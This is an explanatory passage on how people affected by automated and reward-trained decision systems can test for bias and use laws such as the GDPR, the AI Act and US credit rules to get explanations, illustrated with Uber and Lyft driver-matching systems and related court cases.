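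To test that, the employer can run her application again with only her religion changed. A single pair of runs may mislead if the model's output varies by chance. If her application has a 30 per cent chance of an interview whatever her religion, the first run will reject her and the second accept her 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of the time. If 200 runs of each version give interview rates of 30 and 45 per cent, chance is a poor explanation, because a gap that large would occur only about twice in a thousand such tests if religion made no difference.

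An operator can also turn off most of the randomness. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring, did this and found very little variation between repeated runs. Running the same file 200 times would then reveal almost nothing new, but changing the file's wording can still change the decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that even the models that were best at judging candidates reversed many of their decisions when someone rewrote a résumé without changing the competence it showed.

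The employer should therefore try many wordings and include a harmless change for comparison. If adding "volunteers at a mosque" reverses 30 of 100 decisions and "volunteers at a chess club" reverses 29, the model is sensitive to wording, and the employer has found no particular effect of religion.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking every decision for bias and optionally sending suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. The candidate could then learn how many points she lost because of details linked to a protected characteristic, such as race, which would give her something specific to challenge. However, the check uses only two queries per decision, which may be too few for a language model that is highly sensitive to wording.

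An audit of many applications can't replace a test on her own application. Arcuschin and colleagues found a difference of 3.7 percentage points, or about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. This is good evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't show which applicants religion affected.

The applicant usually can't run the test herself, because she would need the employer's instructions, the same version of the model and anything else the model looked up about her. The employer can't run it either unless it has kept all of these. Whether the employer must keep them, or give her any reasons, depends on the law. If a recruiter made the final decision, the test can show only how her religion affected the model's recommendation, and she would still have to find out how much the recruiter relied on it.

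## What does the law let an affected person know and challenge?

A person's rights depend on where she lives, what the decision is about and how much a human was involved in making it. In the United States, a bank that refuses someone a loan has to give specific reasons, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision. A debtor in the EU can ask for more, including a review by a person, but mostly only if no human took a real part in the decision. None of the laws below is specific to reward-trained systems, and the two main court rulings concern credit scores that are not known to be reward-trained, so applying them to a learned policy requires some legal argument.

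### What the GDPR gives the debtor

Suppose the imaginary tax office is in an EU country and issues warrants without an official looking at them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives the debtor several rights.

| Articles | When they apply | What the debtor gets |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | The office obtains data about her | Notice of solely automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences for her |
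| 15 | She asks | The same information and a copy of her data |
| 22 | A solely automated decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies, and safeguards if one does |

Article 22 of the GDPR lets an operator make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person in only three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

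A tax office would rely on a law that authorises its automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR requires that law to contain "suitable measures" to protect the affected person but does not list them. Under the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, these measures must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

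The GDPR's phrase "envisaged consequences" matters more for a reward-trained system than for a credit score. The office issues the warrant because it expects a levy to follow, so a notice that didn't mention the levy would leave out what matters most to the affected person. However, the GDPR doesn't specify how many steps ahead an operator has to describe.

The copy of her data may be more useful than any explanation. If it shows no payment in May, she can use a separate right to have the record corrected.

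Article 22 also restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as religion, health or ethnic origin. Such decisions require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The rejected job applicant could rely on this if an employer's language model counted her religion against her, but she would still have to prove that it did.

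### When a score counts as a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The agency told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

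The Court of Justice said that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The judges concluded that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision.

The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so operators must comply even if nobody complains.

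A tax office that bought its policy from an outside firm could face the same argument. The ruling dealt with two separate companies, but its reasoning should also cover an officer who approves nearly every warrant the system recommends. To apply that reasoning, a court would need to know how often officers depart from the recommendations, which New York's developers did not report.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

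Legal scholars have argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The regulation explicitly mentions one only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 refer to information about the logic involved. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, read these articles as mainly granting information about automated processes, without a substantive right to a detailed explanation.

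The Court of Justice of the EU went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, even though the refusal was based on the opposite result.

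The judges found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if the system is complex, the operator has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

People now have a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, but what it must contain is still open to dispute. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same values. The judges did not require this, and suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

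The tax office therefore couldn't satisfy the debtor's right by sending her the equation for action values, and it couldn't refuse to explain the decision because it uses a neural network. A counterfactual might be enough, such as "if you had owed a third less, you would have got a letter", though the office would choose which counterfactual she sees. If she got a warrant only because the system was exploring, the procedure "actually applied" included a random choice, so the office should have to tell her that.

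### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold more detail, and an Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this kind of blanket rule. An operator that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

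A judge might see the reward used to train the tax office's system, while the debtor sees only a summary. This is better than the debtor having to trust the office.

A public authority may also have a defence under national law. The GDPR allows national legislators to restrict the right of access to protect important public interests, including taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A government could use such a restriction to keep some details of audit selection secret, as the IRS does in the United States.

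### Has the EU changed Article 22?

The EU has not changed Article 22, though the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment would have made it easier for companies to argue that an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, even if a person could have made the decision instead.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, found that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to have dropped this change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position the governments had agreed. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that the Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate a final text. The change could return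 in those talks.

The right of access may change more. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would let operators treat a request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. A debtor's single request about her warrant should not count as excessive. However, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

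### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation of decisions that an operator bases on certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

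This right still applies when a human makes the final decision, which is its main advantage over Article 22. It would help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing a language model's ranking. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it doesn't entitle her to a review. It probably wouldn't help the tax debtor, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not collecting tax debts.

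It is less clear when people can start using the right. A law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It postponed many obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, the date given in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those obligations, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. If the amendment did not change that date, an applicant could argue that the right already applies. An operator could reply that Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, and that the classification rules are in the chapter affected by the delay. Until a court or the Commission settles this, applicants can't count on the right before December 2027.

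An affected person may not know that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them. Article 26(11) requires operators using such a system to make or support decisions about people to tell those people. Digital Policy Alert reports that the political agreement behind the amendment set new dates for this requirement.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

Drivers and couriers who get their work through an app have more specific rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive. It covers automated systems that make or support significant decisions about their work, such as who gets which jobs and how much those jobs pay. This matters for reward-trained systems because ride-hailing companies have used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers.

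The directive bars the companies from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while she isn't working. They must tell workers which monitoring and decision systems they use, the main parameters those systems take into account, and how important each parameter is. They must also provide this information before making changes that affect working conditions.

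Dirutigliano and Baldini describe Article 11 of the directive as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. A worker can ask a person at the company to explain a decision and can request a review. If the company suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons. Only a human can decide to suspend or close an account.

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if her country misses the deadline, she has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law in the meantime.

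### Public decisions and recommendations

Since 2016, French law has also let people ask a public authority how an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them. Subject to exceptions such as national security, the authority must disclose the data used and their source, the operations the algorithm performed, and the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights it applied to that person's case. This applies even if the algorithm only assisted an official.

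A French debtor might therefore get an explanation of a warrant even if an officer made the final decision. She could also argue that the discount factor and hardship penalty count as parameters, because changing either can change the outcome from a warrant to a letter.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main parameters that determine what their recommender systems show users. A platform that trained its system to maximise viewing time would almost certainly have to mention viewing time to describe those parameters honestly. But this general description doesn't explain why a particular person saw a particular video.

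### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its clearest right to reasons applies to credit decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the specific principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal policies or say the applicant's score was too low. A typical notice gives up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the applicant's credit limits.

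This right doesn't depend on how the lender made its decision. A lender that used a reward-trained system couldn't satisfy it by telling an applicant that refusing her had the highest action value. The lender would have to identify what in her application led to the refusal, which might require a method such as feature attribution. If the system had refused her as an experiment, none of the usual reasons would be true.

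The notice that Regulation B requires doesn't have to include the reward the system was trained on, and the regulation gives the borrower no right to a human review. It also doesn't require a notice when a lender acts on an account because the borrower has fallen behind. A microloan company could therefore train a system to choose between a reminder and a threatening phone call for late borrowers, and it wouldn't have to send them this notice.

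### State laws in the United States

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covers AI systems that play a substantial role in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, government services and some other areas. After an adverse decision, the operator has to explain the reasons, how much the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person can correct her data and, where applicable, appeal. Operators don't have to reveal trade secrets, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

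Colorado's legislature later postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and legislators had left room for further changes. Anyone in Colorado should therefore check the current law before relying on the 2024 text.

One proposal from the 2025 debate would have let people request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision. Such a list would suit a credit score reasonably well, but for a reward-trained system it would leave out the expected levy, as any list of features would.

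California's privacy regulations start to apply to automated decisions in January 2027. They cover larger businesses that use technology to replace human judgement in areas such as lending, housing, work and healthcare. A person can ask about the system's logic and the outcome in her case. She can also opt out, but in some situations a business doesn't have to allow this if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

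Separate California employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which could help a rejected applicant who has to prove what happened. A September 2026 law targets firings by AI alone. The outcomes of disputes under such a law are likely to depend on how much a manager did before agreeing with the system.

### The UK's looser version of Article 22

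The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, though decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still strictly limited. A person still has the right to be told about a significant automated decision, respond to it, get a human involved and contest it. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a company shouldn't be able to avoid these rights by having a manager approve every recommendation without reading it.

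### Is a small effect on a ranking a decision?

Many reward-trained systems only influence a list that also depends on other things. The laws differ on how much a system has to contribute before a person has any rights:

| Law | How much the system has to contribute |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It decides alone, or its output plays a determining role |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The operator bases its decision on the output |
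| Platform Work Directive | It takes or supports the decision |
| French law on public decisions | It contributes to the decision |
| US Regulation B | No minimum, since the right doesn't depend on AI |
| Colorado's 2024 act | It plays a substantial role |
| California's privacy regulations | It replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making |
| UK rules | No human is meaningfully involved |

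Suppose an employer receives 200 applications and interviews the top 20. A program scores each applicant out of 100, and a bandit algorithm adds up to three points based on how similar applicants have performed. Without the bandit's points, two of the people interviewed would have been replaced by two others, so the bandit changed the result for only four people.

The learned value alone probably doesn't have the "determining role" that SCHUFA's score had, because it makes no difference to 196 of the 200 applicants. But it is only one part of the ranking, and if nobody looks at the applicants below 20th place, the ranking as a whole determines all 180 rejections. The ranking is then a strong candidate for a decision under Article 22. The bandit's points are part of its logic, so the two people who lost their interviews should be able to learn about those points.

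If a recruiter instead reads all 200 applications and treats the ranking as one consideration among several, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even for an applicant who would have got an interview without the bandit. She would need a law with a lower threshold, such as Article 86.

Reward-trained systems also make many small decisions about the same person. If a dispatch system gives a driver two fewer €9 trips a day than she would otherwise have had, she loses €18 a day, or €3,960 over 220 working days. The company could argue that no single trip affects her significantly, and the wording of Article 22, which refers to "a decision", gives that argument some support. But it would be strange if a company could avoid the law by dividing a large loss into hundreds of small ones. The SCHUFA judges wanted to prevent operators from getting around Article 22, which supports considering the trips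 together, but their case didn't involve a series of small decisions. Uber drivers have brought related disputes to court.

### Is the reward part of the logic?

The Court of Justice interprets "logic" broadly, as all relevant information about the procedure and principles an operator applies when using personal data to reach a result. It also refers to official guidelines that ask operators to find simple ways to explain the rationale or criteria for a decision. In the tax office, the rationale is to collect as much money as possible after costs, and the office would struggle to explain why the system selects a warrant over a letter without mentioning that aim.

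One can reasonably argue against including the reward. Once the designer has trained the policy, the office can run it without calculating rewards. The reward isn't information about the debtor, and she can learn without it which of her data mattered. Different rewards can also produce the same decision. In the earlier example, she gets a warrant whether the hardship penalty is zero or 700, so one could say the exact figure explains nothing about her case.

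That argument works better for the exact figure than for the reward as a whole. The debtor doesn't need to know whether the penalty is zero or 700 to understand the procedure, but she does need to know that the office is trying to maximise revenue. On the stronger reading, "logic" includes a plain description of what the system was trained to achieve and any major consideration the designer left out. It is less clear that "logic" includes the precise weights, especially if the operator claims they are a trade secret. The weights matter most when a small change in them would reverse the decision, as it would with a penalty of 755.

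A language model used in hiring is different because its developer's reward had nothing to do with the job. An applicant should first ask for the employer's instructions to the model, which describe the decision criteria much better than the reward does. She would have a stronger case for learning about the reward if the employer had trained the model further to select people who stay for a year.

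### Which version of the policy must the operator explain?

Suppose the office issued the debtor's warrant in March. In June it added a hardship penalty of 800 and retrained the system, so the warrant is now worth 350 and the letter 390. The debtor asks for an explanation in September. If the office runs her March file through its current policy, the result will be a letter, which doesn't explain why the office issued a warrant.

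CK was in much the same position, having been refused as a bad risk and later given a good score. The Court of Justice held that the operator had to explain how it obtained the "actual" result, and repeatedly referred to the procedure "actually applied". The natural conclusion is that the tax office has to explain the March version. If it then seizes the taxpayer's wages in October, it should explain the seizure using the October version, even though the March version issued the warrant because it predicted a levy would follow.

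The September version can still help her. She could argue that she would have received a letter under a policy that takes hardship into account, and ask an officer to withdraw the warrant. The right to an explanation doesn't guarantee that the officer will agree, since an office can improve its policy without admitting that every earlier decision was wrong.

All this depends on whether the office has kept the March version. Article 15 doesn't explicitly require it to store old policies, but the GDPR makes operators responsible for demonstrating compliance, and an office that deleted the policy would struggle to show that its explanation is accurate. The GDPR also limits how long operators may keep personal data. That limit is a reason to delete old case files eventually, but a weak one for deleting a policy that contains no personal data while people can still challenge its decisions.

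Keeping every version of a simple system takes little storage. The bandit that chose between three wordings of a letter might change after every reply, but the office could restore any version from six numbers: the average result for each wording and the number of times it had been tried. A large neural network that learns continuously takes much more storage. An operator that finds this too expensive can instead retrain the network once a month and keep 12 copies a year.

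## What happened when Uber drivers challenged its algorithms?

Since 2020, Uber drivers in Europe have gone to courts and regulators over how the company's software offers them trips, sets their pay and blocks their accounts. They have won several times, mostly over blocked accounts. But they have achieved much less against the system that matches them with passengers, which is the only one of these systems that Uber has described as reward-trained.

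| What the software decides | Known to be reward-trained? | Main disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Which driver gets a trip | Partly, by Uber's own account | 2023 ruling on access to information, 2026 collective claim |
| What the trip pays | No | 2023 ruling on access to information, 2026 collective claim |
| Whether to block a driver's account | No | 2023 ruling and penalty, 2026 fine |

### How Uber puts a value on a place

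Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* explains that sending each passenger the nearest free driver can look good at the time but leave another part of the city short of drivers later. The company's engineers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the value of a driver being in a particular place at a particular time.

The state consists mainly of the time and the driver's location. Completed trips bring a positive reward, and idling brings zero. Uber describes the rewards in terms of how busy drivers are and how many trips the network handles, which may not match what drivers earn.

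Each recorded trip gives the network a new estimate for the place where the driver started:

V(S) ≈ γ^ETA · r + γ^ETD · V(S′)

Here V(S) is the value of the starting state, r is the reward for the trip, and V(S′) is the value of the state where the driver ends up. ETA is the time until the pickup, ETD is the time until the driver reaches the destination, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a trip brings a reward of 20, time passes in steps of ten minutes, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. The driver picks up the passenger after one step and drops him off after three. If the destination is the central station, worth 100, the estimate is 0.95 × 20 + 0.857 × 100 = 104.7. If it is a quiet suburb worth 40, the estimate is 53.3. If half the trips from a starting point went to each destination, that starting point would be worth about 79.

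Waiting lowers a place's estimated value. A driver who waits half an hour in the suburb without a trip earns nothing, so that record gives the suburb a value of 0.857 × 40 = 34.3. Places where drivers often wait end up with low values, and so do places whose trips lead there.

Uber adds the network's estimates to the score that ranks possible pairs of drivers and passengers, which nudges drivers towards places with higher estimated values. The resulting matches change where drivers are and produce new records, and Uber retrains the network on those records every week. If the estimates become less accurate, the matching program automatically gives them less weight. To explain why a driver missed a trip on a given Tuesday, Uber would therefore need that week's network and a record of how much weight its estimates had at that moment.

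Uber also uses the values to position self-driving cars. It says it is exploring ways to learn a policy directly, which would give reward training a larger role in each match.

### How Lyft's system differs

Lyft introduced a reward-trained matching system across all its markets in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes that system in more detail than Uber describes its own. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked for Lyft at the time or had worked there earlier.

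Every few seconds, the system gives each possible pair of waiting passenger and available driver a weight, then picks the set of pairs with the highest total. Even without any learning, a short wait can help. Suppose driver A is three minutes from a passenger and driver B is two minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger appears, ten minutes from A and five from B. If B has already gone to the first passenger, the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. If the system had waited, it could have sent A to the first passenger and B to the second, for a total of 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

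Reward training supplies the weights. Lyft's system estimates what an average driver in a given state will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am makes $300 before she stops and another makes $150, being in Oakland at 7 am is worth $225. The weight of a match is its advantage, meaning how much better the driver should do with this trip than an average driver in her position:

Δ = r + (1 − p) · (γ^d · V(s′) − V(s))

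In this formula, r is the expected reward from the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, V(s′) is the value of the destination, and V(s) is the value of the driver's current location.

In a simplified example without cancellations or discounting, a passenger wants a trip that pays $20 and ends in a district worth $80. Two drivers are equally far away, one at the station, which is worth $100, and one in the suburb, which is worth $40. The advantage is 20 + 80 − 100 = 0 for the station driver and 20 + 80 − 40 = 60 for the suburban driver, so the suburban driver gets the trip.

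The fare and the destination were the same for both, so the station driver lost the trip because she was in a good place to get another. She might have been waiting there for an hour, but waiting time isn't among the factors Azagirre and colleagues list, so the system may keep treating her as an average driver at the station, with good prospects. If Lyft told her only that another driver was "a better match", she could reasonably suspect that her rating or her record had counted against her.

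The two companies made different choices that affect how easily they could explain such a case:

| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Time and place | Time, place, vehicle type, local supply and demand |
| Reward for idling | Zero | Zero |
| Method of estimating values | Neural network | Weighted sum of values for areas, times and other factors |
| Updates | Weekly | Continuous |

Lyft decided against a neural network because it considered one "not transparent enough" to run such an important system in real time. Its staff can see how much a district or an hour of the day adds to the value. But the values change all the time, so Lyft would have to store them at each match to explain that match later.

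Azagirre and colleagues define the reward in one place as the driver's earnings and in another as the trip fare, which includes Lyft's share. If the reward is the fare, the system may favour a trip on which Lyft takes a large cut over one that pays the driver more. A driver who wanted to know what the system was maximising would need to know which definition it used.

### What the reported gains mean for a driver

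Uber reports that it uses its learned values in over 400 cities and that, in its experiments, they raised driver earnings by 0.52 per cent and reduced passenger cancellations by 2.2 per cent. Lyft reports a 13 per cent fall in requests for which it could find no driver, 3 per cent fewer cancellations, and more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. It also says that drivers gained, but its results table has no figure for their earnings.

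The experiments were better designed than New York's before-and-after comparison. Both companies switched the new method on and off at different times and compared the results. They couldn't assign half the drivers to each method, because moving some drivers around a city changes the trips available to all of them. In 2021, Lyft switched between methods for a month everywhere it operated. During that month, a driver's chance of getting a particular trip depended partly on which method was running, and Azagirre and colleagues don't describe any notice to drivers about this.

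For a driver who makes €600 a week, a rise of 0.52 per cent is worth about €3. That figure is also an average, which would still rise by 0.5 per cent if half of Uber's drivers gained 5 per cent and the other half lost 4 per cent. The published result would not refute a complaint from the drivers who lost.

### The Amsterdam rulings of April 2023

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so Dutch courts have heard most of the drivers' cases. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three of them. The drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, were asking for information under the GDPR.

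The first case concerned Uber's matching, pricing and ratings. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) reports that when drivers asked for their data, Uber gave them only a general description as a PDF. The second case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. The third was against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers* (2023), the drivers in that case wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys.

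The court granted most of the requests but refused one driver's. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), reports that the companies had to name the factors in a decision and give their respective weights "at an aggregated level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

Uber and Ola objected that this would expose their trade secrets. The judges replied that withholding everything was unnecessary and disproportionate, since the companies could protect their secrets while giving partial information. Nearly two years later, the Court of Justice of the EU also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

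Uber also argued that the deactivations were not solely automated because people had reviewed them. The court found on the facts that these reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

That finding was crucial because the court held that drivers had a right to information about the logic of a decision only if it was solely automated and had legal or similarly significant effects. Metikoš objects that this leaves out people whose cases are mostly decided by an algorithm before a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The SCHUFA ruling later in 2023 closed part of this gap, for scores that play a determining role in a decision.

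IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings* explains that even on the narrow reading, the drivers had a right to learn about matching and pricing. The court must therefore have accepted that these systems can affect drivers significantly, even though a single missed trip may cost only a few euros. This is the best support so far for considering a long series of small decisions together.

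The rulings don't establish that Uber's matching was already reward-trained. Uber's engineering article is dated 2 July, without a year, so it doesn't show when Uber introduced the learned values. If the same test applies to those values, Uber would have to tell drivers that time and place determine the value of a position, and roughly how much that value counts relative to other factors, such as the distance to the passenger. The station driver would then know how the system works in general, but not why it passed her over at 4.15 on a Tuesday, unless Uber also gave her the two values, 100 and 40.

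### A penalty for inadequate reasons

Six months later, three drivers were back in court because they thought Uber had not properly explained why it had deactivated their accounts. On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court agreed with two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the judge thought Uber had given the third driver a sufficient explanation.

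The penalty for not complying was €4,000 a day with no upper limit. It had reached €584,000, or 146 days' worth, and was still growing. The judge called the failure to comply "serious", according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). The drivers' union ADCU, writing under the same title, adds that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information for commercial reasons.

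These accounts date from the days after the ruling, so they don't show how much money the two drivers eventually received or whether another court later changed the amount.

A daily penalty addresses a weakness in the right to an explanation. An operator that loses nothing by sending a vague answer can wait to see whether the person has the money and patience to go back to court. At €4,000 a day, delay quickly costs more than finding out what happened. But the drivers first had to win an appeal and then prove that Uber had not complied, which few people could do without a union's support.

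The dispute was about suspected fraud, and nothing published about the fraud checks shows that they were reward-trained. They may have worked like a credit score, using a model or a set of rules to flag unusual behaviour and then applying a fixed response to each flag.

### The €825 million fine

French drivers took a different route. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 of them. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because of Uber's headquarters. The complaint led to three fines, which CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists:

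| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated deactivation of accounts |

The last fine covers deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

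Uber disputes much of this. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers the software blocked for suspected fraud. A brief suspension may still cost a driver a week's rent, even if the software was wrong about the detour.

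Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October 2026, when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber are also unresolved. Reuters notes that regulators' headline fines are often reduced or cancelled after years of appeals.

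Again, nothing shows that the system was reward-trained. A program can block every driver whose average rating falls below a set figure without being trained. The fine still matters to operators of reward-trained systems, because Article 22 of the GDPR would apply in the same way if a learned policy blocked the accounts.

### The 2026 claim over pay and trips

On 2 September 2026, a Dutch foundation, Worker Info Exchange International, filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. It is the first of these disputes to demand that Uber stop setting pay and allocating trips the way it does now. The claim covers everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania, according to the foundation's summary, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, which the court has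 published.

The claim makes three allegations:

1. Uber sets pay and allocates trips without human involvement, in breach of Article 22.
2. It trains machine learning systems on drivers' personal data without a legal basis and without telling them enough about it.
3. It sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023.

The foundation wants Uber to stop the practices in the first two allegations, destroy the personal data it has used for them, and compensate drivers. It also wants Uber to hand over what it gained at their expense.

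The foundation says that until about 2020, Uber paid drivers fixed rates for time and distance and mostly sent them to nearby passengers. Uber then gradually moved to "dynamic pay", which software sets separately for each trip. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that, according to the foundation, drivers don't know or understand what determines their pay.

The second allegation could apply to the reward-trained part of matching even if Uber's description of it is accurate. The network uses only time and place to value a position, but it learned those values from records of individual drivers' trips and waiting times. Uber could reply that the finished network describes places, not people. The claimants could answer that Uber had to process drivers' data to build the network and now uses what it learned from them to position self-driving cars.

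### Do two drivers get different pay for the same trip?

The most serious accusation is that Uber predicts the lowest pay each driver will accept. The Bulgarian newspaper report *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията* (24 Chasa, based on ITV News) describes the claim that Uber tracks which trips drivers accept or refuse, and when and where they work. Two drivers could then get different offers for the same trip.

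An invented example shows why a company might want to do this. A passenger pays €20, and the company can offer the driver €12 or €15 and keep the rest. If the driver refuses, the company earns nothing.

| | Company's expected share at €12 | Company's expected share at €15 | Offer that earns it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who rarely refuses | 0.90 × 8 = €7.20 | 0.95 × 5 = €4.75 | €12 |
| Driver who often refuses | 0.50 × 8 = €4.00 | 0.90 × 5 = €4.50 | €15 |

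The driver who needs the work most, and therefore rarely refuses, gets €3 less. This doesn't require reinforcement learning. An ordinary model could predict the chance that a driver accepts each offer, and a fixed rule could then choose the more profitable one. So the accusation, even if true, wouldn't show that the pay system is reward-trained.

Worker Info Exchange International's campaign website, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, calls it "apparent" that Uber trained its algorithm on drivers' histories to maximise its own profits. Uber rejects this inference by the claimants and says that pay depends on the trip, not on the individual driver's behaviour. The factors it lists include traffic, demand, the destination, surcharges and promotions.

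Uber's engineering article doesn't support the accusation, because it is about matching rather than pay, and the inputs it describes are the time and the driver's location. But it covers only one part of the matching score and doesn't explain how Uber calculates an offer, so it doesn't disprove the accusation either.

Uber has also argued in its defence that drivers are free to refuse trips. In ECO's *Motoristas movem ação contra a Uber por violação de dados e remunerações* (2026), a spokesperson says drivers see the exact destination and the pay before they decide. A driver can use this information to judge whether €12 is worth her time, but not to find out whether someone else would have got €15 for the same trip.

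An independent expert with access to the system could settle the matter by rerunning several thousand past trips and swapping only the drivers' histories. If Uber is right, the offers won't change. Drivers can't run this test themselves, and comparing screenshots works poorly because two drivers rarely get an offer for the same trip at the same moment.

### How much have drivers lost?

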